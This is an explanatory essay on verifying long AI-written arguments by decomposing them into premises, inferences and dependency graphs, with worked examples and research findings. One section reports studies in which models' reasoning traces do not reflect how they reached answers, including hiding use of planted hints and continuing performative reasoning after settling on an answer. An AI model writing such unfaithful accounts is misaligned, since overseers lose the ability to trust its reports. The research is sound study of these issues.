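# How people check long AI-written reasoning by breaking it into premises and inferences

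## What people face when they check long AI-written reasoning

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write research reports, legal analyses, engineering recommendations and mathematical proofs, some of them hundreds of pages long. People have to decide whether to rely on these texts, often without enough time to read every line closely. The quality of the prose is a poor guide, because a wrong argument can read as well as a right one. An older method, familiar to referees and teachers of logic, is to break the text into the statements it assumes and the steps it builds on them, and to examine those.

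Examining an argument's individual steps can settle a dispute that opinions about its conclusion would leave open. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, recall that in 2011 the mathematician Nelson claimed that the Peano axioms, the standard rules for the whole numbers, contradict one another. The claim was very far from the mainstream, but Nelson withdrew it because of a subtle flaw at one place in the argument, which he readily accepted.

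### Premises, inferences and two kinds of mistake

A premise is a statement that an argument uses but doesn't derive from its other statements. An inference is a step from one or more statements to a new one that is supposed to follow from them. The conclusion is the statement that the whole argument is meant to support. An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if all its premises are true. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are true.

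Suppose a model writes a memo for a city arguing that the loaded lorries on a certain road are too heavy for an old bridge. Its premises are that the bridge can safely carry at most 20 tonnes and that the lorries weigh more than that. The argument is valid, but it is unsound if the 20-tonne figure comes from a survey of a different bridge, and checking the logic won't reveal that error. If the memo instead argued that the bridge must be safe because two loaded lorries crossed it last week without damage, the premise might be true but the inference would be bad. In both cases, the reviewer learns whether the memo gives a good reason to believe its conclusion, but not whether the bridge is safe, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

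Strictly valid inferences appear mostly in proofs. In a forecast or a medical recommendation, the premises usually make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it, so the reviewer has to judge whether they support it strongly enough.

A reviewer can accept an argument that is wrong (false acceptance) or reject one that is right (false rejection). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a clear case of false acceptance by AI reviewers. GPT-6 Pro, an OpenAI model, drafted a proof of a conjecture from 2022, and a proof-checking system called OSVerify found a major error in it. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three further reviews by ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding system Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

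False rejection gets less attention, perhaps because rejected arguments tend to disappear. Klowden and Tao observe that mathematicians are very sceptical of surprising claims, even when the arguments turn out to be correct line by line. A more common cause of false rejection is a passage the reader cannot follow. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, interviewed 87 editors of mathematics journals and 8 people who work for the journals' publishers. He found that referees rarely find a straightforward mistake. More often they find a gap they cannot fill themselves. The author can usually fill it, but occasionally withdraws the paper. A reviewer who counts every such gap as an error will therefore reject many good arguments, but ignoring the gaps will let bad ones pass.

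### Traces, summaries and finished texts

A reviewer may be checking a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before its answer. In a trace, the model tries an approach, drops it, redoes a count, and sometimes contradicts what it wrote a page earlier. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) describes DeepSeek R1's traces as often extremely verbose even on simple problems. Participants in the study rated raw traces the least interpretable of the four kinds of text tested.

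Many products show a shortened account of the trace, called a trace summary, instead of the trace itself, and the difference is easy to miss on the screen. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a study of how models count, cautions that some providers present a paraphrase of a hidden trace as the model's reasoning. The summary may omit a bad step in the trace, so a reviewer who finds no errors in the summary has learned rather little about the reasoning behind it.

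A finished analysis or proof is written for a reader, so its writer removes the false starts, puts the steps in order, and deliberately leaves some things out. Greiffenhagen points out that mathematicians skip routine steps with phrases such as "it is easy to see that", because a proof with every detail written down would be too long for anyone to take in. Readers accept this practice, but the skipped steps may contain a significant error.

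### Whether the argument is right, and whether the model used it

Whether an AI-written argument is correct is easily confused with whether the text shows how the model reached its answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, defines a faithful reasoning trace as one that reflects the intermediate information the model relied on, and adds that such a trace may still be incorrect. Conversely, a model may reach an answer by some internal shortcut and write a flawless derivation that played no part in reaching it.

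In one example from the counting study, a leading model gave a correct answer, but its trace contained no argument for it. Asked to count 198 items, the model abandoned its tally at 93, wrote that it had no precise way to verify the number, and said it would "settle on 198 as my count".

A model can give a correct answer even when its written reasoning, or trace, is invalid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on models trained with valid, minimal worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, where traces can be checked for validity. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. When the researchers scrambled some of the words in the training traces, the models stayed nearly as accurate, although none of their traces passed verification. Bhambri and colleagues trained small models on traces that were deliberately wrong but always ended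 in the correct answer, and these models did not consistently answer worse than others. Both studies test whether traces are correct, not whether they faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* notes that a model may have done useful reasoning internally without writing it down.

Most direct tests of faithfulness have found that traces do not reliably show how the model reached its answer. One common test plants a hint in the question and checks whether the model uses the hint and mentions it in the trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reviewing this work, cites Chen and colleagues (2025) among those who found that models frequently answer on the basis of the hint without mentioning it. Another test compares when a model's internal state settles on an answer with when that answer appears in the text. Across nine models and seven sets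 of test questions, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that the two often fail to match, most commonly because the model keeps writing out reasoning after it has settled on an answer. The models in that study were fairly small ones with openly available weights, so the exact pattern may not hold for the strongest systems. Emmons and colleagues (2025), also cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, observed that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written reasoning to get the answer, but readers still cannot assume in general that a trace records the computation.

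How much it matters that written reasoning is faithful to how the model reached its answer depends on what the reviewer wants to know. A reviewer checking whether a theorem is true can ignore the model's inner workings, because the proof's validity depends only on what is written. But finding out why a model turned down a loan application requires faithful reasoning, and checking the inferences won't establish that the reasoning is faithful. Long analyses often involve both kinds of question. For example, if a software report includes the claim that the model ran the tests and they all passed, that claim is a premise about something the model did, which the reviewer can check in the log of the test run.

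### Why length makes checking harder

Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, each with a 0.99 probability of being right. The probability that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The argument is therefore more likely than not to contain an error, even though any given step is almost certainly right. Each step would need a 0.999 probability of being right to raise the probability for the whole argument to about 0.90.

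The calculation simplifies in at least two ways. First, it treats steps as independent, but real steps share premises and methods, so errors tend to cluster. For the same average error rate, this makes the chance of a text with no errors higher than 0.37. Second, a conclusion can survive a wrong step. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints in which OpenAI claimed progress on central mathematical problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes and outside experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. Klowden and Tao explain that a local slip is more likely to be repairable in the spirit of the original when the proof has a clear strategy for its key difficulties. Long texts so often contain an error somewhere that asking whether one exists is often the wrong question,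 and the reviewer needs to find the errors that matter.

### Three hours to write, days to referee

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results that shows how large the problem has become. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that it contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, produced by an internal model that the company had given about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That figure measures computing, so the elapsed time may have been different.

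The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed estimated that refereeing one mathematics paper takes eight to ten hours on average. Spending 50 hours was "not unusual", one person remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks, and one referee's report described spending several months on a 53-page text. At eight to ten hours each, refereeing 722 manuscripts would take one person about 5,800 to 7,200 hours, or three to four years of full-time work. At 50 hours each, it would take about twenty years.

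This is a rough estimate. Manuscripts in the same family presumably overlap, which would save time. But the averages describe ordinary papers, and the release includes a 199-page proof of a result about the Riemann zeta function, the longest that *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) discusses. Checking also takes expertise, and one of Greiffenhagen's editors thought that for some papers "maybe five people in the world" can read through all the details.

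Even in the eight to ten hours, referees do not check every line. They told Greiffenhagen that they look for the overall structure of the argument, find the turning points, and read those closely. They also go by the author's record in the field, and by what Klowden and Tao call the "smell" of a proof, the impression an experienced reader forms before checking any step. Both shortcuts are less reliable for AI-written manuscripts. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman notes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, that the named author of each paper in the release was "OpenAI". Klowden and Tao warned earlier in the year that AI-written mathematics could look flawless and still contain elementary mistakes. The models have improved a great deal since, but the eleven preprints suggest that the remaining errors can get past a developer's own reviewers.

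To help readers check the results, OpenAI supplied complete computer-checkable versions of the proofs for 42% of the problems, by Leech and colleagues' count. By 10 October, four days after the release, three proofs had been removed from the collection and fourteen others had needed repairs, a rate that Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Only ten of the results came with any account of the model's attempts. The repository labelled these accounts "reasoning traces", but Leech and colleagues objected to the label because the accounts are compressed summaries.

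Mathematics is in some ways the easy case, because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a correct step. Even so, *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), on a contest in AI-assisted proving, treats validation as an emerging central bottleneck. The imbalance between writing and checking extends beyond mathematics. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* quotes Tao as saying that, in science generally, people can now generate thousands of theories for a single problem and then have to verify and evaluate them. Referees in the empirical sciences report spending only two to six hours on a paper, but they take much of the laboratory work on trust. It is unclear who or what a reader would be trusting when a model wrote the analysis.

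A reviewer with limited time has to check selectively. The reviewer first breaks the text into premises and inferences and records which statements rest on which, then chooses what to check first, tests each chosen premise or inference, and combines the results into a verdict on the whole. Reviewers tend to accept fluent and believable arguments, and experiments have partly measured how well people review AI reasoning. AI reviewers and sampling can reduce the work, and formal proof can reduce it further where the subject allows. Checking individual steps will still miss some errors, because they lie in what the argument leaves out or in the question it addresses.

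## Breaking an argument into premises and inferences

A reviewer who breaks down an argument produces a dependency graph, a diagram or list showing which earlier statements each statement depends on. Philosophers and mathematicians developed several ways to make one long before language models existed. Models can now draft one for a text that nobody has time to break down by hand.

### Taking a hospital memo apart

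The following example is invented. A hospital is considering a triage tool, software that helps emergency nurses decide how urgently each patient needs care, and a model has written this memo:

> The hospital should buy the triage tool. Its emergency department handles 36,000 visits a year, and in the trial the tool saved 15 minutes of staff time per visit. That comes to 9,000 hours a year. At $50 an hour the saving is $450,000, well above the annual licence fee of $300,000.

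The reviewer starts with the conclusion, because it determines which of the other claims matter. Long reports often state their conclusion several times, more boldly in the summary than in the body, so the reviewer writes down the version people will act on. In this case, the conclusion is that the hospital should buy the tool.

Next the reviewer lists the claims, one to a line, leaving out repetition and background. The reviewer marks each claim as a premise or as derived by asking whether someone who had only the other claims could work it out. Words like "therefore" are a weak guide, because a writer can put one in front of a new assumption. A claim with a citation still counts as a premise, since the memo takes it from elsewhere. The reviewer then links each derived claim to the claims it directly uses.

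| No. | Claim | Status | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The department handles 36,000 visits a year | Premise | |
| 2 | The tool saves 15 minutes of staff time per visit | Premise | |
| 3 | The tool saves 9,000 hours a year | Derived | 1, 2 |
| 4 | An hour of staff time costs $50 | Premise | |
| 5 | The tool saves $450,000 a year | Derived | 3, 4 |
| 6 | The licence costs $300,000 a year | Premise | |
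| 7 | The tool saves more than it costs | Derived | 5, 6 |
| 8 | The hospital should buy the tool | Derived | 7 |

The arithmetic is right. At 15 minutes each, 36,000 visits come to 540,000 minutes, or 9,000 hours, which is $450,000 at $50 an hour. A reviewer who checked only the calculations would approve the memo.

But suppose the trial report shows that staff measured the 15 minutes only on visits for minor complaints, which account for a third of the total. The claim that the tool saves 15 minutes per visit then combines a measurement on 12,000 visits with an assumption about the other 24,000. If the tool saves no time on those other visits, it saves 3,000 hours in total, worth $150,000, which is half the licence fee. The advice reverses, although every calculation is still valid. To cover the fee, the tool would have to save an average of 7.5 minutes on the unmeasured visits.

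### Supplying the hidden premises

Even if the tool did save 15 minutes on every visit, the memo's dollar savings would depend on another premise, that the hospital stops paying for each hour saved. Nurses on fixed shifts earn the same whether a patient takes 30 minutes or 45. The 9,000 hours amount to about 25 hours a day across the whole department, in pieces of 15 minutes. Unless the hospital cuts shifts, overtime or agency staff, it will spend $300,000 and get shorter queues but no savings on staff. Shorter queues might be worth the money, but the memo contains no argument for that.

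To find a hidden premise, the reviewer takes one inference and tries to describe a situation in which the listed premises are true but the derived claim is false. The hidden premise is whatever rules that situation out. For the last step of the memo, one such situation is that the tool saves money but sends some patients with heart attacks to the back of the queue. That step therefore also depends on the premise that the tool doesn't make triage less safe. A reviewer could keep finding hidden premises for a long time, so it's reasonable to stop at those that nobody involved would doubt.

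Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* that adding the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true" makes any argument valid. For the memo, that premise would be "if the tool saves 9,000 hours, it saves $450,000", which doesn't help the reviewer judge the argument. The premise about paid hours is more useful because the hospital's finance office can check it.

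Hidden premises are common. Ryu and colleagues ran an automatic system on 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, newspaper columns and language models. The system produced about eight premises per argument, and a model classified 41% of those premises as implicit. This figure is only a rough guide to how much a reviewer will have to supply, because it depends on how the system fills gaps and some of the added premises will be uninformative connecting statements.

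Listing premises separately also helps show what people disagree about. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) asked graduate students to judge whether criticisms in peer reviews of AI papers were factually correct. The students often disagreed when a criticism mixed true and false premises or relied on an unstated false assumption, because they weighted the parts differently. The researchers then had people and models score each premise separately, and combined the scores. People and models agreed more this way than when they scored whole criticisms, though still only moderately.

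Reviewers can add hidden premises by the way they phrase a question. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) gives the example of checking the claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928. A natural question, "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?", takes for granted that there were Oscars that year, but the first ceremony was in 1929. The paper's method has a model split the question into three: whether there was an Oscar in 1928, if so whether a Bollywood film won it, and if so which one. A reviewer of the hospital memo who asks "What will the hospital do with the money it saves?" similarly takes for granted that it will save money.

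The measured benefit of removing such assumptions is small. On BioNLI, a set of biomedical claims, a model that checked claims directly scored between 72% and 78%, depending on the wording of its instructions. Most of the gain came from breaking the claims into questions, which raised scores to between 77% and 78%. Rewriting the questions to remove their assumptions added at most one percentage point. On a set of claims from Wikipedia, the rewriting lowered accuracy under two of three sets of instructions. Roy Dipta and Ferraro didn't check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of assumptions, so the test may understate the benefit of careful rewriting.

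### Toulmin's layout and argument maps

In 1958, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a layout for everyday arguments that includes a place for the hidden premise. The claim rests on data, and a warrant, which writers often leave out, justifies the step from the data to the claim. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier such as "probably" shows how strong the claim is, and a rebuttal lists the conditions under which it would fail. In the memo, the trial result is the data, the yearly saving is the claim, and the unstated warrant is that the visits in the trial were typical. A reviewer who fills in the layout has to state the warrant, and would probably notice the problem with it. The layout is less helpful for deciding whether the warrant is any good. *Using Critical Questions to Evaluate Written and Oral Arguments* (2018) notes that Toulmin's model has dominated research on argumentation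 but offers few tools for judging an argument's quality.

An argument map covers a longer chain of reasoning. *Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills* (2015) describes it as typically a box-and-arrow diagram in which the boxes contain propositions and the arrows represent inferences. Cullen, Fan and colleagues taught students one version, described in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (2018). In it, a green bracket marked "because" connects a claim to the reasons for it, a red bracket marked "however" connects a claim to objections, and a dashed border marks a premise that the text leaves implicit.

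The map also distinguishes claims that support a conclusion only in combination from claims that support it independently. The number of visits and the minutes saved per visit belong under one bracket, because neither supports the 9,000 hours without the other. If the memo also argued that the tool shortens waiting times, that claim would go under a separate bracket, because it would still support buying the tool if the financial case failed. A numbered list doesn't show this difference unless the reviewer notes it.

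Cullen and colleagues tested whether learning to draw such maps improves people's reasoning. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. They and 56 other first-year students took the logical reasoning part of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of the term. The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the comparison students about 0.5 more. The difference was 0.71 standard deviations, which is large for a teaching experiment. A grader who didn't know who had taken the seminar also gave the seminar students' essays higher marks for structure, accuracy and understanding, though there were only 15 of these essays.

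The researchers couldn't assign students to the seminar at random. Seminar students also spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets and got detailed feedback, while the comparison group had no equivalent training in analysing arguments without maps. It's therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the maps. The students also made maps themselves, and someone who is given a finished map of an AI's argument does much less of the work. Separate experiments have tested displays of that kind with reviewers.

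### Structured proofs and how finely to divide

For a stricter version in mathematics, Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, recommends writing a proof as a hierarchy of numbered steps. Each step has its own proof, which is either a line listing the facts it uses or another set of numbered steps. Readers can stop at the top level or read the proof of any step they doubt.

Lamport tried this on a four-sentence proof from a respected calculus textbook. The proof shows that a function whose slope is positive throughout an interval is increasing there. It begins by choosing two points a and b in the interval, with a less than b. When Lamport wrote this as a numbered step, he couldn't justify it, because the book's definition allows an interval to contain a single point or none. The textbook doesn't explain how to fix this, but it is enough to assume that a and b are two such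 points and prove that f(b) is greater than f(a), because "increasing" is a statement about any two points in the interval.

Lamport found another omission by imagining a curious child who asks "Why?" after each assertion. The proof uses the Mean Value Theorem, which says that somewhere between a and b a function's slope equals its average slope, (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a). The theorem applies only to continuous functions, so the child would ask why this one is continuous. The answer is a theorem 36 pages earlier in the book, which the proof never mentions. He therefore split the step into three: the function has a slope everywhere from a to b, so it is continuous there, so the Mean Value Theorem applies. The corollary was true, but the structure showed exactly where each of the two gaps in its proof was and how to fill it.

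The hierarchy also shows where each temporary assumption applies. Lamport observes that in ordinary prose it can be hard to tell how long an assumption stays in force. An AI-written forecast may assume 3% growth in one scenario, then use the resulting figure ten pages later as though it were established. In a structured proof, a result that depends on an assumption can be used only within the part of the proof that makes it. A reviewer can apply the same rule to a report by adding "if growth is 3%" to every claim that depends on that assumption.

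The evidence that structured proofs help people find errors is mostly Lamport's own experience over twenty years. He describes a mathematician who rewrote a textbook proof in structured form to find a known error. The mathematician found it only when Lamport asked to see the proof and he had to type it up for him. Lamport concludes that the structure makes finding errors possible but not inevitable. Few people have adopted the method. In a note on *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport recalls that the mathematicians who heard him present it were open to his ideas but still not ready to try them.

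Lamport says that how finely to divide a proof depends on its purpose. Someone checking whether a theorem is true should add detail wherever a statement isn't completely obvious, while someone explaining it should consider what the reader already knows. He finds that proofs read best with about 4 to 10 steps at each level.

In analyses and recommendations, a workable rule is to split a claim when one part could be false while the rest is true and the parts need different checks. The claim about 15 minutes per visit needs splitting, because the trial report is enough to settle it for low-acuity visits but doesn't cover the others. The calculation of 9,000 hours can stay whole. With a 100-page report, the reviewer can first write down each section's conclusion, link those conclusions, and then examine only the sections that the main conclusion depends on. Splitting every claim as far as possible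 produces more links to get wrong and more items to read. A referee of one of Lamport's longest proofs complained that it didn't clearly separate trivial manipulations from surprising ones.

### How models extract the structure

Most systems that do this automatically were built to help another model check the reasoning, but a person would want to see the same output. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, a format called Natural Program. The model first numbers the facts given in the question, then, as it reasons, labels each step with the numbers of the statements it uses. A checker, which was the same model in the paper's tests, receives one step at a time with only the statements that step uses.

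They tested Natural Program with GPT-3.5 on 100 worked solutions from each of six sets of problems. Half of the solutions contained mistakes. When the model judged whole solutions in the ordinary format, it was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, because it passed nearly everything. With Natural Program it was right 69% of the time. It caught 54% of the faulty solutions instead of 7%, but it also passed fewer of the valid ones, 85% instead of 97%. Much of the improvement came from limiting which earlier statements the model was given when it checked each step. When it checked step by step but was given all the earlier statements, it was right only 57% of the time. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so only the comparison between methods is still of interest.

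Most AI-written text doesn't come with numbered links, so someone has to recover them afterwards. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, have a model do this for solutions to mathematics problems. They define the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. (Some of these are themselves derived, so "premise" here means anything a step directly uses.) If Pᵢ is that set for step sᵢ, and F is 1 when a step can be verified from a given set and 0 when it can't, the definition has two parts:

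- F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1, so the set is sufficient.
- F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ, so the set contains nothing unnecessary.

The researchers compared two ways of finding a step's premises. In the first, the model sees everything up to that step and lists all its premises at once. In the second, it considers each earlier step separately and answers whether the later step uses it. A 40-step solution requires 780 questions with the second method, instead of about 40. On correct solutions to grade-school problems, the second method helped GPT-4o find 99% of the true premises, up from 94%, but 75% of the premises it listed were right, down from 89%. The model tended to include steps that mattered only indirectly, as if it had linked the hospital's $450,000 directly to the number of visits.

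With the method that needs less computation, the three best models found about 89% to 98% of the premises across four sets of problems, and 69% to 86% of the premises they listed were right. Mukherjee and colleagues care more about the share of premises found, because a checker needs every premise but can usually ignore extra ones. Another model, o1-preview, produced the answer key. Two of the researchers checked about a tenth of it by hand and disagreed with 4 of 71 premise labels.

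Showing a checker only the extracted premises helped it find errors. GPT-4o's accuracy in classifying steps rose from 69% to 80% on grade-school problems and from 67% to 76% on competition problems. But it also marked more correct steps as wrong, so its accuracy on correct solutions to the competition problems fell from 99% to 92%. The researchers also used the links to find accumulated errors, which are steps that are right in themselves but rest on something wrong.

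*Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) treats the size of each piece and the amount of surrounding text as two separate choices. In its first test, the best way to divide the calculation was obvious. Each neighbouring pair in a row of four-digit numbers is added to make a shorter row, and this repeats until one number remains. Half of the examples contained a wrong digit. The checker saw either the whole calculation or each addition alone with the two numbers it used. Its F1 score is high only if it both passes correct calculations and finds the first error in wrong ones. With two starting numbers there is one addition, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did equally well both ways. With eight there are 28 additions, and the model scored 49.5 out of 100 on the whole calculation and 98.1 on separate additions.

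For ordinary worked solutions, Fang and colleagues treated each paragraph as one piece and gave the checker all the earlier paragraphs. They tested this on solutions from ProcessBench, in which people have marked the first wrong step. On olympiad problems, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 65.2 this way, compared with 35.9 when it read the whole solution at once. It found the first error in 55% of the faulty solutions, up from 22%, but passed 80% of the correct ones, down from 90%. On the MATH problems it scored 72.7, compared with the 66.5 reported for Mukherjee and colleagues' method.

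This result differs from the finding that checkers do better when they see less, but the two involve different material. In a pyramid of sums, each step has exactly two obvious inputs. In prose, a model has to guess what a paragraph relies on, and if it guesses wrong, the checker lacks something it needs. Fang and colleagues argue that this is why paragraphs with full context work better for prose. Their comparison with the earlier method changed both the size of the pieces and the amount of context, so it can't show which mattered more. A person reviewing a report could sensibly start by dividing calculations finely and prose by the paragraph, then split a paragraph further when something in it looks doubtful.

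*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) tries to write out what the text leaves unsaid, which none of these three methods requires a model to do. It translates each step into formal logic, and a separate program called a solver checks whether the step follows from what is already established. If it doesn't, a model looks for a supporting premise in the question, the source document or common sense, and the solver tries again. The system labels steps that still fail as contradictory, ungrounded or impossible to translate.

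In the researchers' example, a rule grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent, and Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father. The model writes that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from his year of birth alone, so the system adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. At the end, the user gets a list of the premises and their sources. The solver has shown that the translated conclusion follows from these premises, and the user can check whether they are true.

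The system verified the reasoning behind 45% of answers to logic puzzles, 25% of answers to biomedical questions and 15% of answers to questions on tax law. Verified answers were right more often than answers overall, with a larger difference on the puzzles (94% against 76%) than on the biomedical questions (84% against 81%). On the tax questions, 80% of all answers were right, but only 13% were both right and verified. Some of the right answers that the system didn't verify may have rested on bad reasoning, but a user who relied on it would still have to check most of the right answers in some other way.

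Feng and colleagues also had a model judge the premises. It accepted 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises and found that sources supported 87% to 96% of the premises attributed to them. They warn that the translation can misrepresent a step and that an added premise may be unfounded. No one has yet shown that people reading such a list would notice the bad premises.

### Where decomposition goes wrong

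A claim can change meaning when a reviewer takes it out of context. If an early section of the hospital's trial report defines "visit" as a low-acuity visit, the sentence "the tool saves 15 minutes per visit" is true there but misleading in a list of separate claims. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a 2023 paper by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, provides indirect evidence that isolation can reduce accuracy. Their model answered 86.0% of questions correctly with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 85.6% when it broke each question into parts and answered them in one continuous text. When it answered each part without seeing the rest, accuracy fell to 81.8%. Isolation also reduced the effect of misleading cues in the original question, such as a user's suggested answer. The model was answering questions rather than checking arguments, but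 a reviewer faces a similar trade-off. Copying definitions and conditions into each claim preserves most of the context that matters.

The links between claims and their premises can also be wrong. In one of Ling and colleagues' examples, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly worked out 0.46 inches for April, but cited the difference without the March figure. A checker who looked only at the cited statement would reject a correct answer. A missing link is more serious in a long report, because if the premise turns out to be false, the reviewer won't know that a claim forty pages later depended on it. If a report has 200 links and a model finds 95% of them, it misses ten.

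Hidden premises are the easiest thing to miss. Mukherjee and colleagues look for premises only among the earlier steps, so their method can't find unstated ones. Natural Program lets a step use common knowledge without listing it, such as the number of days in November, which is convenient when the knowledge is correct and shared. In another of Ling and colleagues' examples, a girl has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, receives more pennies, and the question asks how many pennies she has. The model took "pennies" to mean cents, so it counted the 10 quarters as 250 pennies. The checker missed the error because the steps were consistent with that reading.

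Finally, a model may hide an argument's flaws while restating it. The system that Ryu and colleagues built for *ReviewScore* keeps revising its restatement until the conclusion strictly follows from the premises. When they applied it to a wider range of arguments in their 2026 study, it turned 81% of inductive arguments (which offer evidence that makes a conclusion likely) into deductive ones (which claim to guarantee it). It also failed to represent 82% of informal fallacies properly. The restatements misrepresented premises in 44% of cases and left out essential ones in 20%. A model made these measurements, and the system was designed for a narrower task, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. But the cause is more general, because a system that has to produce a valid argument will produce one even when the original was bad.

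Philosophy teachers encourage students to read arguments charitably, and Cullen and colleagues describe the dashed boxes in their maps as charitable assumptions. This is good practice for understanding a view, but it can hide an argument's faults from a reviewer. A model asked to lay out the hospital memo might write "assuming similar savings on other visits, the tool saves 9,000 hours", and the reader would think the memo was more careful than it was. Ryu and colleagues' 2026 system reduces this problem by having the model look for fallacies before it restates anything and by letting it report an argument as invalid. A reviewer can get some of the same protection by keeping the original sentence next to each restated claim and marking every premise that isn't in the text.

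## Choosing what to check first

A long report can contain hundreds of premises and inferences, and a reviewer with one free afternoon can test perhaps a dozen. A sensible default is to start with the earliest assumptions. If one of them is false, everything that rests on it loses its support, and time spent checking those later steps is wasted. Checking the later steps may also fail to reveal the false assumption, because each step may follow logically from the one before.

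"Earliest" means furthest upstream in the dependency graph, not first on the page. Suppose a model writes a 40-page report that recommends, on page 1, that a company move its warehouse to a cheaper site outside the city. The transport costs on page 9, the staffing on page 15 and the number of vans on page 22 all depend on a forecast of 50,000 deliveries a year, which is in an appendix on page 38. A reader who checked the report in page order would verify all three calculations before reaching the forecast.

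The benefit of checking the forecast before the calculations that use it depends on what happens after the reviewer finds an error. If the company will send the report back for repair, a new forecast means checking all three calculations again, whereas correcting the staffing calculation doesn't change the forecast. If the calculations take an hour to check and the forecast has a 30% chance of needing repair, a reviewer who leaves the forecast until last wastes 18 minutes on average. But if the company only wants to know whether to reject the report, any fatal error is enough, and the reviewer should look for one that is quick to find.

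### First errors and accumulated errors

The first error in a chain of reasoning is the earliest wrong step. Later steps may be accumulated errors, which are wrong only because an earlier step is. If each delivery costs $3 more from the new site, and the report forecasts 50,000 deliveries a year when it should forecast 60,000, then its figure of $150,000 a year for extra transport is an accumulated error. The multiplication is right, but the true cost is $180,000.

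A step can be correct even when an earlier step is wrong. *BioPRM* (2026), a paper on checking laboratory protocols, labels each faulty step separately and doesn't count an unchanged step as faulty merely because an earlier one is. A reviewer who finds a false premise can likewise mark the claims that depend on it as unsupported rather than false. A report with several lines of argument can also contain several errors that don't stem from earlier ones, so a reviewer who stops at the first error may miss others.

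Much of what researchers know about locating errors comes from datasets in which people marked only the first error. *AutoPRM* (2024) follows an early version of this practice from Uesato and colleagues (2022), in which annotators look for the first step that is incorrect or that must be revised to reach the right answer. Every later step also counts as incorrect.

For most of the labelling in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people checking model-written solutions to mathematics problems stopped at the first step they marked as wrong. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions. Stopping at the first error made it easier to compare a checker trained on step labels with one trained only on whether the final answer was right, because the step labels added only the location of the first mistake. It also kept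 labelling costs down, because judging a solution without an easily checked answer already requires looking for its first mistake.

A more basic reason, given by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *ProcessBench*, is that it becomes unclear what "correct" means after a first error. If a solution finds x = 2 when x is really 3, the algebra that follows can be valid and still use the wrong number. Even finding the first error was hard. The annotators had doctoral-level training and reference solutions, but the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of up to five annotators gave the same answer. Among the faulty solutions they kept from the hardest set, the first three annotators agreed on only 48%.

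Zheng and colleagues found that many of the errors came in the early steps, but this is weak support for starting at the top because the solutions averaged only five to nine steps. The location of the first error also depends on the labelling rule. *LeanPRM* (2026) trained a checker to flag the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. As training went on, the number of flags before the annotators' chosen step rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The researchers think the difference in rules explains most of the checker's shortfall on ProcessBench, but they haven't tested this directly.

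Stopping at the first error works badly when a model revises its reasoning partway through. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts a later step as wrong if it builds on the mistake, but as right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. A reviewer can tell these steps apart in the dependency graph, and can ignore errors in an abandoned attempt if the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

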